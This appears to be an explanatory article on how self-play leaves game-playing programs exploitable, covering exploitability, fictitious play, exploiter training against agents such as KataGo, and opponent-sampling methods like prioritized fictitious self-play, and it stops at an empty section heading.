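# Exploiter agents and league training: finding and patching the weaknesses that self-play leaves

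## Why self-play leaves weaknesses and what exploitability measures

Self-play trains a computer program to play a competitive game by having it play against the current version of itself. A learning algorithm makes the program more likely to choose moves that led to wins, and the improved version becomes the next opponent. This needs no human teacher, and the games stay instructive because the opponent is always close to the program's level. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, shogi and Go.

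Self-play also leaves weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This opponent is an exploiter, an agent trained to beat particular other agents rather than to play well in general. Several training methods now produce exploiters on purpose and put them among the learner's opponents, so that the learner has to fix the weaknesses they find. The best known is league training, which DeepMind devised for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Judging whether such fixes work requires a measure of how bad a weakness is, which game theory provides.

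### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A policy is a player's rule for choosing moves. In a large game it is usually a neural network that maps a position to a probability for each move. A mixture picks at random, with fixed probabilities, among several moves or policies. A best response is a policy that earns the highest average payoff against a given opponent. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing policy alone. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such an equilibrium if players may use mixtures. All equilibria of a game give the same average payoff, called the value of the game, and a player with an equilibrium policy gets at least that value on average against any opponent.

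Exploitability is the amount by which a policy falls short of this guarantee:

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the average payoff to an opponent who plays π′ against π, the maximum is over every policy the opponent could choose, and v is the value of the game to that opponent. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy. In many games the two seats differ, as Black and White do in Go. For these games, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) computes the shortfall for each seat and averages the two. It also reports their sum, called NashConv, so a reader comparing numbers across papers has to check which measure each paper reports.

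### A weighted game of rock-paper-scissors

In a modified version of rock-paper-scissors, winning with rock has a payoff of 2, while winning with paper or scissors still has a payoff of 1. The table shows the row player's payoff.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Both players face the same table, so the value of the game is zero. If one player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then against that player rock earns 2s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − 2r. At an equilibrium that uses all three moves, each of these must be zero, since otherwise one move would earn more than the others and the opponent would switch to it. That gives r = s and p = 2r, and since the probabilities add up to one, the equilibrium is rock 1/4, paper 1/2, scissors 1/4. The double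 prize for rock makes rock less common than in the ordinary game and paper more common, because paper beats rock.

A player who overlooks the changed rule and plays each move a third of the time loses an average of (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3 per game to rock. Paper breaks even against this player and scissors loses, so rock is the best response and the uniform mixture has exploitability 1/3. Always playing the same move is more exploitable, with exploitability 1 for rock or paper and 2 for scissors.

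The equilibrium mixture is safe, but it doesn't exploit its opponents' mistakes. It earns zero on average against every opponent, including always-scissors, so a test match between the two would suggest that they are equally good. Finding a weakness takes an opponent that looks for it, and the same is true in card games. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train an agent for Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, and matched it against a nearly perfect equilibrium policy. The equilibrium policy won, but it took only about 30% of what a best response could have taken. By exact calculation, the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player who moves at random.

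### Three ways self-play goes wrong

The simplest form of self-play is iterated best response, which *InnateCoder* (2025) describes as computing each new policy against only the latest one. In the weighted game, if training starts from always-rock, the successive best responses are always-paper, always-scissors, and always-rock again. Each new policy beats its predecessor in every game, so a training log would contain only wins for the new policies, but exploitability repeats the cycle 1, 1, 2 indefinitely. Averaging the policies over a cycle gives the uniform mixture, which still loses 1/3 per game to rock.

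In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) trace this cycling to self-play's assumption that a policy which beats its predecessor also beats everything before it. The assumption holds in transitive games, where every policy has a rating f and the result between two policies v and w is the difference f(v) − f(w). In a purely cyclic game, a policy's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and add that few games are purely one or the other. Self-play makes progress on the transitive part but can cycle indefinitely on the cyclic part.

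The size of the cyclic part depends on the game, and opinions on it have differed. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) treats chess and Go as mostly transitive and StarCraft II as highly non-transitive. The Go study by Wang and colleagues counts against the hope that loops fade as players get stronger, since their exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the exploiter.

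Forgetting is a separate problem, although cycling makes it worse. Training keeps adjusting a network's single set of weights to its current games, so once the current opponent stops using a strategy, nothing in the training maintains the network's answer to it. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues measured this in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a cut-down version of AlphaStar's training with one map and one of the game's three races. They took each agent's worst win rate against any of its own past versions and averaged it over the run. The average was 46% for plain self-play and 71% for a mix of self-play and games against past opponents, with the difficult ones sampled more often.

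Keeping old opponents helps only if one keeps enough of them. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports experiments on repeated rock-paper-scissors in which naive self-play cycled, as expected. A variant that trained against saved policies but dropped the earlier half of the history ended with a policy that some of the dropped ones could exploit.

Self-play can also leave weaknesses without any cycling, because all its training positions come from games between two copies of the same policy. If neither copy steers towards a certain kind of position, the network gets no practice there and has to extrapolate. This does no harm against a copy, but an unusual opponent can reach such positions deliberately. Timbers and colleagues found a case in their own Go agent, a reimplementation of DeepMind's AlphaZero. On almost full boards, it was confident of winning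 positions that it would lose under computer scoring rules once both sides passed. Their best guess is that the agent had met such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten how they end. If so, the weakness came from both narrow experience and forgetting, which are probably hard to distinguish in a trained network.

Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to discover, because a copy stumbles on them and the learner adapts. Those that remain are in situations that two copies don't reach when they play each other. Ordinary optimisation failures can also leave weaknesses. *DiffFP (2025)* notes that progress can stall even in a transitive game, because learning gets stuck in a local minimum or the network cannot express the policy it needs.

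### What theory promises, and about which policy

In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play, a procedure that does find the equilibrium. In every round, each player plays a best response to a mixture of the opponent's moves, weighted by how often the opponent has played each one so far. This differs from iterated best response only in that the player responds to the whole history instead of the latest policy. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game.

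In the weighted game, if both players open with rock and stay with their current move whenever two moves are tied, they play rock once, then paper 4 times, scissors 4 times, rock 8 times, paper 20 times, scissors 12 times, and so on in longer and longer runs. The table shows the frequencies at the end of some of the scissors runs.

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
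|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 49 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 121 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 9,801 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The average approaches 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, but the moves themselves don't improve. They keep cycling in the same order, and at every one of these moments the move just played is scissors, which loses 2 per game to rock after 9,801 rounds just as it did after 9.

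A cancellation between the two players' earnings explains why average policies behave so much better than the policies that make them up. A player's regret is the amount by which the best single fixed move would have out-earned the player's actual choices over all the rounds. When the two players' regrets are added, their actual earnings cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Dividing the remainder by the number of rounds gives the summed exploitability of the two average policies. Any procedure whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds therefore drives the averages to equilibrium, but the argument gives no guarantee about the policy played in the last round. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) relies on the same link between regret and exploitability.

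Fictitious play can converge slowly. In the table, exploitability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that this rate holds for weighted rock-paper-scissors games with any number of moves, provided both players start alike. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that it holds in all zero-sum games. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted the version of the conjecture that lets an adversary break ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gave a game with ten moves per player in which the error after t rounds shrinks only as t^(−1/3), although no ties occur after the first step. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence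 of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then constructed, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which the error shrinks as t^(−1/k). The game for k = 4 has only 20 moves per player, and halving the error there takes sixteen times as many rounds. These games were built to be hard, so they rule out a general guarantee of fast convergence but don't show how fast a typical game converges. Outside two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play may not converge at all.

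Robinson's theorem is about the average policy, but the network that comes out of a self-play run is the last policy. Playing the average would mean keeping the policies from the whole run and drawing one at random before each game. Averaging the networks' weights comes with no such guarantee. The learner also took small steps against its current self. It never computed a best response to its history, or an exact best response to anything. Small steps of this kind do not necessarily converge either. Lazarsfeld and colleagues recall an earlier result that gradient descent with a constant step size moves away from equilibria that mix all the moves. For weighted rock-paper-scissors, they prove that with a large enough step and from almost any start, gradient descent ends up cycling through the single moves, as fictitious play does.

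### Ratings and losing lines

The usual measure of a game program is its Elo rating, which assigns each player one number and predicts the chance of a win from the difference between two numbers. A single number cannot represent a loop, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that Elo ratings carry no information in rock-paper-scissors. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example with three agents in which one wins most of its games against both others but gets the same rating as an agent that beats only one of them. A rating is also a kind of average over whichever opponents took part. A program that beats 999 opponents out of a thousand and loses every game to the last one will have a very high Elo, but its exploitability, which depends only on the worst opponent, is as bad as it can be. The AlphaStar experiment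 on forgetting shows a milder version of this problem. Plain self-play reached an Elo of 1519, only slightly below the mixed method's 1540, even though its record against its own past versions was much worse.

Two agents can be equally exploitable even when one is much better than the other. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the exploit. Exploitability cannot be computed exactly in large games, because a best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points. Researchers therefore train an exploiter and record how much it wins. This gives a lower bound, since a better exploiter might win more, and failing to find a weakness does not prove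 that there is none.

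## How an exploiter is trained against a fixed agent

An exploiter has an easier learning problem than a program trained by self-play, because its opponent doesn't change. The researcher freezes the target agent (several papers call it the victim), so the target's network stops learning. The target may still choose its moves at random, but the odds of each move in a given position stay the same, so it acts like part of the game's rules, as dice do in backgammon. The exploiter is therefore playing a one-player game, which standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can handle.

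Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out this reduction. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game goes from state s to state s′ when the exploiter takes action a and the target takes action b, and let π(b | s) be the target's policy. The exploiter then faces the transition probabilities

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

These stay constant during training. They depend on π, so the exploiter can't work them out from the rules of the game alone and has to learn by playing.

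The exploiter plays a batch of games against the frozen target, the learning algorithm updates the exploiter's network, and the updated network plays the next batch. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. They train only on positions where the exploiter is to move, because their network learns partly by imitating the moves in its training data, and the target's moves would teach it to play like the target. Each game therefore yields half as much data about moves as a game of self-play. Training ends when the exploiter wins often enough or the computing budget runs out. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses this stopping rule for its Go exploiters, and league training has a similar one.

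### Access to the target

The basic loop needs only the target's moves, which is called black-box access. Gleave and colleagues showed that this can be enough in simulated robot games. Other researchers had trained the targets, which were humanoid and four-legged robots, by self-play against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million timesteps. The exploiters trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as long, and received a reward only at the end of each game.

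In one game a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The exploiter, playing the blocker, won 86% of the time without standing up, while a normally trained blocker won 47%. The exploiter lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner's network responded with bad actions. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the exploiter but did worse against the normal blocker. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the exploiter's success. The method did less well in humanoid sumo, where a player that falls over loses. The exploiter learned to kneel, and it won less often than an ordinary opponent did against two of the three targets.

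Gray-box access also lets the exploiter run the target's network on any position, so an exploiter that looks ahead can predict the target's replies before choosing a move. White-box access means reading the network's weights, so the exploiter can start as a copy of the target, or such a copy can be trained to predict the target's moves more accurately. Wang and colleagues used gray-box access, which is available to anyone who can run a copy of the program.

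### When the exploiter never wins

An exploiter that starts with random moves will lose almost every game to a strong target. If the only reward is the result, all its moves then look equally bad and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Timbers and colleagues ran into this when they attacked saved versions of their own AlphaZero agent in chess. Their exploiter beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more, which they attributed to a lack of wins to learn from. Even with search, the agent couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, so there were almost certainly ways to beat it that the exploiter hadn't found.

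The usual remedy is a curriculum, in which the exploiter first plays a weak version of the target and moves on to a stronger one when its win rate passes a threshold. Wang and colleagues used 28 stages against KataGo, whose developers publish saved networks from its whole training history. The first 11 stages used 11 of these networks, from an early, small one to the strongest, all without search. The other 17 stages used the strongest network and increased its visits, the number of positions its tree search examines before each move, from 2 to 131,072. The exploiter moved up at a 50% win rate in the early stages and at 75% once the target was searching.

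The exploit changed during training. Early exploits that beat the first network did not work well against later ones, and the finished exploiter did badly against the first network. So the early stages seem to matter mainly because they let the exploiter win often enough to learn, rather than because they reveal a milder form of the final weakness.

The spacing of the stages also matters. In one of Tseng and colleagues' later runs, a jump from 4 to 8 visits cut the win rate so sharply that learning almost stopped, and they had to add the steps in between. The same run stalled again when it moved from 128 to 256 visits too early, and recovered after they returned to 128. They usually raised the threshold from 75% to 90% for targets with 512 visits or more, because games at that level take a lot of compute and it helps to learn as much as possible from games with fewer visits first.

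An exploiter can also get a learning signal by predicting more than the game's result. KataGo's training method teaches the network to predict which player will own each point of the board, as well as who will win. Wang and colleagues trained their exploiter with the same method, so it could learn something about Go even from games it lost.

A good starting policy also helps, but it influences which weakness the exploiter finds. Timbers and colleagues suggested starting their chess exploiter from a network that had learned to predict the results of the target's self-play games. Wang and colleagues preferred random weights, partly because their access rules forbade copying the target and partly to make the exploiter explore instead of becoming a better ordinary Go player. Tseng and colleagues saved computation by starting from existing exploiters. To find a different kind of attack, they used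 a version saved before the exploiter had found its usual one.

Search can make an exploiter much stronger if it models the right opponent. A Go program searches by building a tree of possible continuations, and in self-play it predicts the opponent's moves with its own network. An exploiter plays nothing like its target, so Wang and colleagues' exploiter uses the target's network to predict the target's moves in the tree. This ignores the target's search, so it underestimates a target that searches. A more accurate version runs the target's whole search at each position where the target is to move, which multiplies the computation by the target's number of visits. For an early exploiter playing KataGo at 8 visits, the accurate version raised the win rate from 15% to 88%. For the final exploiter, it made no difference in tests up to 128 visits.

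Timbers and colleagues also put the target's policy inside the exploiter's search. In poker, the search samples the target's hidden cards with the probabilities implied by the target's policy and its bets so far. Searching with the real cards would give the exploiter information that no legal opponent has.

### The attack on KataGo

The humanoid robots were not especially good at their games, so it was unclear whether much stronger agents have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They estimated that its strongest network played at the level of a weak professional when it didn't use search, and far above any human when it searched with 4,096 visits.

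Wang and colleagues' first exploiter needed only the equivalent of 20 days of training on one V100 graphics processor. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo was set to use, an area doesn't count as territory if a few hopeless enemy stones remain in it. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and the exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games.

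They ran the full curriculum against KataGo with this ban in place and got an exploiter that wins in a different way. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The exploiter builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network usually gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The exploit doesn't depend on the passing ban, since it also works against the ordinary program:

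| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The exploiter used 600 visits in all these games. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the exploiter needed at most 14% as much compute. Tseng and colleagues later put KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days and the share at 10%. Evaluating a position with the exploiter's small network takes about a fiftieth of the arithmetic that KataGo's needs, and the exploiter played only a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Most of the exploiter's training compute went to the last stages of the curriculum, where KataGo examined tens of thousands of positions for every move.

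Wang and colleagues tested the exploiter against people to check whether it had found a specific weakness in KataGo or whether they had found a way to train a stronger Go player with little compute. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The comparison is slightly unfair because the exploiter's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of a human's, though the researchers doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much.

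The exploit is also more general than a memorised sequence of moves. Without further training, the exploiter won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Both rates are low, but a beginner would normally win no games. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy by studying the exploiter's games and beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each playing at 100,000 visits, without help from a computer.

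### Measuring exploitability with an exploiter

Timbers and colleagues turned this kind of training into a general measure, which they call approximate exploitability. They train an exploiter for each seat in the game and add up what the exploiters earn on average:

approximate NashConv(π) = Σ_i u_i(exploiter_i, π)

The value of the game cancels because one seat's value is the negative of the other's, so the measure works even in games whose value is unknown. As with any exploiter's score, the result is only a lower bound.

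We can measure how far a trained exploiter falls short of the best possible result only where that result can be calculated exactly. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, neural-network exploiters achieved between 86% and 97% of it. Timbers and colleagues also tested the method on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with a restricted choice of bets, against simple scripted players. The exploiter won 99% of the available winnings against a player that moves at random, but only 69% against one that always calls.

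Local best response, an older method made for poker, had the opposite problem. It found 99% against the player who always calls but only 65% against the random one, because it looks only a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will call. The size of the gap therefore depends on how well the method suits the target, and can't be determined from the exploiter's score alone.

Training an exploiter is also an inefficient way to measure how exploitable an agent is in a small game. In Leduc poker, computing an exact best response took 30 microseconds, while training an exploiter took 150 seconds, about five million times as long.

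Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used exploiters to track the training of Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker, a game of bluffing about the digits in the players' hidden hands. At different points in Solly's training, they froze it and trained an exploiter against two copies of it in the three-player game. The exploiters earned about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. An exploiter network with hidden layers four times as large did no better, which suggests that network size wasn't the limit. A different algorithm or longer training might still have produced a stronger exploiter.

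The exploiters were still more informative than matches against people. In the two-player version, expert humans won 52 of 100 hands against Solly, which is too close to half to show a weakness, while an exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands.

If the training procedure stays the same, a fall in the exploiter's score is fair evidence that the target has become harder to exploit. A single failed attempt is much weaker evidence, as the chess result showed. When Tseng and colleagues attacked a series of retrained KataGo networks, three seemed unusually robust. A later exploiter beat all three, and the researchers concluded that the earlier exploiters had probably got stuck during training.

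### Three definitions of robustness

Every Go program that anyone can build probably loses to some line of play, so none would meet a standard of zero exploitability. Tseng and colleagues propose three standards that are more practical.

A human-robust program avoids mistakes that people wouldn't make. The definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person with ordinary skill. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if the observer can never find a point where the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The observer chooses the moment because the person would otherwise have to foresee the program's blunders. KataGo fails this test against the ring attack, since an amateur who took over in time would simply capture the small group inside the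 ring.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of producing a successful exploiter. For a policy π that uses a fixed amount of computation I per move, the robustness at level p is

R_p(π) = min { C(A) : A ∈ 𝒯 and win rate(A, π) ≥ 1 − p }

Here 𝒯 is a set of training methods, C(A) is the computation that method A uses, and the win rate is that of the exploiter A produces, which may use at most I computation per move. Nobody can try every method, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound on R_p. Repeating π's own training produces an equally strong opponent, which wins half its games, so robustness at the 50% level is at most the computation used to train π. With white-box access, robustness at that level is zero because the attacker can copy the network.

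To illustrate the definition, the table gives the win rates of Wang and colleagues' exploiter, saved at three points in training, against KataGo with the passing ban and 4,096 visits. The last column uses the later estimate of KataGo's training compute.

| Exploiter's training in GPU-days | Win rate | Level p | Share of KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 64.6% | 35.4% | 3.5% |
| 1,206 | 94% | 6% | 5.6% |
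| 2,223 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 10.3% |

An attacker satisfied with a 94% win rate could have stopped after using little more than half of the final compute. Expressing the attack's compute as a share of the target's training compute makes it easier to compare targets of different sizes. But the share falls whenever the figure for the target's training compute rises, even if the attack's compute stays the same. This happened when the estimate for KataGo was revised.

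Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's win rate against an exploiter rises as the program uses more computation per move. The program's overall score is its slowest rise across a chosen set of opponents. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had the program play a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If extra search helps much less against the exploiter than against the copy, the program isn't robust in this sense.

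Extra search helps KataGo little against the exploiter. Increasing it from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move lowered the exploiter's win rate only from 97% to 72%, and a single move at 10 million visits takes more than an hour on a fast home computer. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits. Each position was the last point in the game where KataGo could still have won, and it chose a losing move every time.

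## Choosing which past opponents to train against

An exploiter trains against a single frozen target. A program that has to play well against many kinds of opponent needs to train against varied opponents, and the easiest to obtain are its own earlier versions. Its developers save frozen copies of the network, called snapshots or checkpoints, during training. Before each training game, a matchmaking rule picks either one of these copies or the current version as the opponent. Pure self-play always picks the current version.

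### Playing the whole past equally

The simplest method gives every past snapshot the same chance of being the next opponent. Researchers call this fictitious self-play, after Brown's fictitious play, because the learner trains towards a best response to the average of its past strategies.

The convergence guarantee for fictitious play covers only the average policy, so a developer who wants to rely on it needs a way to play the average. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, do this with neural fictitious self-play, which gives each player two networks. The first learns by reinforcement learning to beat the opponents it meets, so it approximates a best response. The second learns to imitate the moves the first has chosen over the whole run, so it approximates the average policy.

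Averaging policies in a game with many moves requires weighting each policy's action at a position by how often that policy gets there. Suppose one poker policy always reaches a certain position and raises there, while another reaches it in one game out of ten and then folds. A player who picks one at random before each game will raise on 10 out of 11 visits to that position, rather than half. Heinrich and Silver get these proportions right by sampling whole games, so that each position appears in the data as often as it comes up in play.

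During training, each player uses its best-response network in 10% of games and its average network in the rest. Its opponents therefore face mostly its average policy, with slightly more weight on its latest one. If the player used only the average network, it would never produce the best-response moves that the average network has to imitate. When Heinrich and Silver raised the best-response share to 50%, progress levelled off.

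In Leduc poker the method reached an exploitability of 0.06, which fictitious play with exact calculations typically reaches after about 1,000 rounds. Its average network learned from a store of 2 million moves, filled by reservoir sampling, which gives every move since the start of training the same chance of being kept. When the store held only the most recent moves, training diverged.

AlphaStar has no second network and draws its opponents directly from the saved policies. Vinyals and colleagues note that with uniform sampling, the learner plays many games against opponents it already beats almost every time, and it learns little from those games.

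### Weighting opponents by difficulty

Their remedy is prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which samples opponents by how hard they are for the learner. If x_B is the estimated probability that the learner beats snapshot B, the next opponent is B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C)

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. AlphaStar uses two weighting functions:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

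f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

Suppose the pool holds three snapshots, which the learner beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, f_hard gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing each weight by the total of 0.90 gives the shares in the table, which also shows the shares for other values of p.

| Rule | Share of games against the 90% opponent | Against the 50% opponent | Against the 20% opponent |
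|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (p = 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f_hard, p = 1/2 | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| f_hard, p = 2 | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| f_hard, p = 10 | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| f_var | 18% | 50% | 32% |

Training raises the learner's average result over the games it plays, so an opponent counts in proportion to its share of those games. Under uniform sampling, the learner maximises its average win rate over the pool. Under f_hard, a small gain against opponent B counts in proportion to (1 − x_B)^p. For small training steps, this amounts to reducing the sum of (1 − x_C)^(p+1) over all opponents. As p grows, the largest term dominates the sum, and in the limit only the opponent the learner beats least often matters. This is why Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst-case win rate.

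The difference is largest when one snapshot has found a rare exploit. Suppose a learner wins 90% of its games against each of 999 snapshots and loses every game against one other. Uniform sampling gives that last opponent 0.1% of the games, so learning to beat it would barely raise the learner's average win rate. f_hard with p = 2 gives it 9% of the games.

f_hard depends only on the win rate, so it gives the same weight to an opponent with one trick, which the learner could soon learn to answer, and to one that is better at everything. The learner may never win against the second kind and so learn nothing, like the chess exploiter in the previous section. The other function, f_var, avoids this problem by favouring opponents at what *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls "roughly the same level".

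The f_var weighting peaks at a win rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. AlphaStar uses it for main agents that are struggling and for some of its exploiters. But an opponent that always beats the learner is never selected, so training with f_var can't repair a weakness that makes the learner lose every game.

Both functions need up-to-date win rates. An opponent with an estimated win rate of 100% gets no further training games, so without other games the estimate would stay at 100% even if the learner had since forgotten how to beat it. AlphaStar's developers ran separate evaluation games throughout training to keep the estimates current. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) uses a safeguard that takes less computation in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game.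 The method weights opponents by f_var but spreads 10% of the sampling evenly over the whole pool.

### How much the rule matters

In the forgetting experiment described in the first section, Vinyals and colleagues also tested PFSP alone and uniform sampling of past opponents. The Elo ratings in the table come from games against a fixed set of test agents, and the win rates are read from the published figure.

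| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Uniform sampling of the past | 1,143 | about 70% |

Agents trained only against past opponents forgot little but were much weaker, probably because they met their most advanced opponent too rarely. PFSP produced agents 130 Elo points stronger than uniform sampling did, though the two were almost equal on forgetting. The opponent pool contained no exploiters, so the comparison hardly tests f_hard's main advantage, which is the weight it gives to rare counter-strategies.

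In the card game Big 2, training against the current opponent also produced greater ordinary playing strength. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared self-play with sampling opponents from earlier checkpoints. Self-play scored higher in all three tests, by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points with one learning algorithm and by 3.7 to 6.1 with another. According to the paper, old checkpoints add variety but weaken the pressure from an opponent that improves along with the learner.

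Measuring an agent's exploitability requires training a new exploiter against it, because neither Elo nor a record against past versions measures it. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) reports such a test in a simple fighting game. The PFSP agents played 80% of their games against the current version and the rest against 16 stored snapshots, weighted by f_hard with p = 1/2. In direct matches, they beat the agents from every other method, including two versions of plain self-play. McDonald and colleagues then froze all the agents and trained 15 exploiters against those from each method. The exploiters did not do significantly worse against PFSP than against plain self-play.

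Another method in the same study, EMAgnet, keeps the network close to a running average of its past weights. Its agents beat both versions of plain self-play in direct matches, but the exploiters did best against them, so winning more matches was a poor guide to exploitability. McDonald and colleagues tuned all the methods only roughly and don't claim to rank them definitively. Only a fifth of the games used old snapshots, so a larger share might still help.

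PFSP did much better in a simulated drone chase. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained three pursuers with nets and one evader. They ran half the episodes against the latest opponent and half against past ones, weighted by f_hard with p = 2. Instead of a win rate, they used a score that is higher for quicker catches, so an evader that survives for a long time counts as a hard opponent even if the pursuers eventually catch it.

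The PFSP pursuers caught the PFSP evader in 88.4% of episodes, while pursuers trained only against the latest evader caught it in 22.5%. This comparison favours the PFSP pursuers because they had trained against earlier versions of that evader. But they also caught the evader from the other training run more often, in 93.3% of episodes, compared with 50.9% for the pursuers that had trained with it. Gavin and Bronz did not train new exploiters against the finished policies, so their results show that PFSP produced stronger players, but not whether those players were harder to exploit.

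### Fixed shares and bounded pools

Many systems use simpler rules that don't require win rates. *SkyNet* (2026), a system for the card game Skyjo, trains against the current policy 70% of the time and otherwise against a checkpoint drawn uniformly from a pool. OpenAI also trained OpenAI Five, its program for the team game Dota 2, against past versions of itself in a fixed share of games.

Other rules favour recent snapshots, and *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) makes the strength of this preference adjustable. Favouring the newest opponents too heavily may hold the learner back. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, progress tended to level off after about 3 million steps of sampling that favoured recent snapshots, and the next 3 million steps drew mostly on a broader range of older ones.

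A growing pool needs more and more evaluation games, so some developers limit its size and have to decide what to discard. AlphaHoldem, a poker program, keeps the K best snapshots. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes an adapted version in which the current agent plays every member of the pool at regular intervals and replaces the lowest-rated member if its own Elo rating is higher. Leenders and colleagues keep at most eight snapshots of the learner and usually discard the one that the learner beats most often.

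These two rules can treat the same snapshot in opposite ways. If a snapshot beats the current learner but loses to everything else in the pool, its Elo rating is low, so the K-best rule would discard it early, even though it exposes a weakness that the learner still has. The rule used by Leenders and colleagues would keep it until the learner had learned to counter it. Murgoci and colleagues add a separate store of past checkpoints and a set of hand-written weak players to the K-best pool. They want to teach the agent to exploit poor play, which requires opponents that the K-best pool would exclude.

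### Weaknesses that no saved policy exposes

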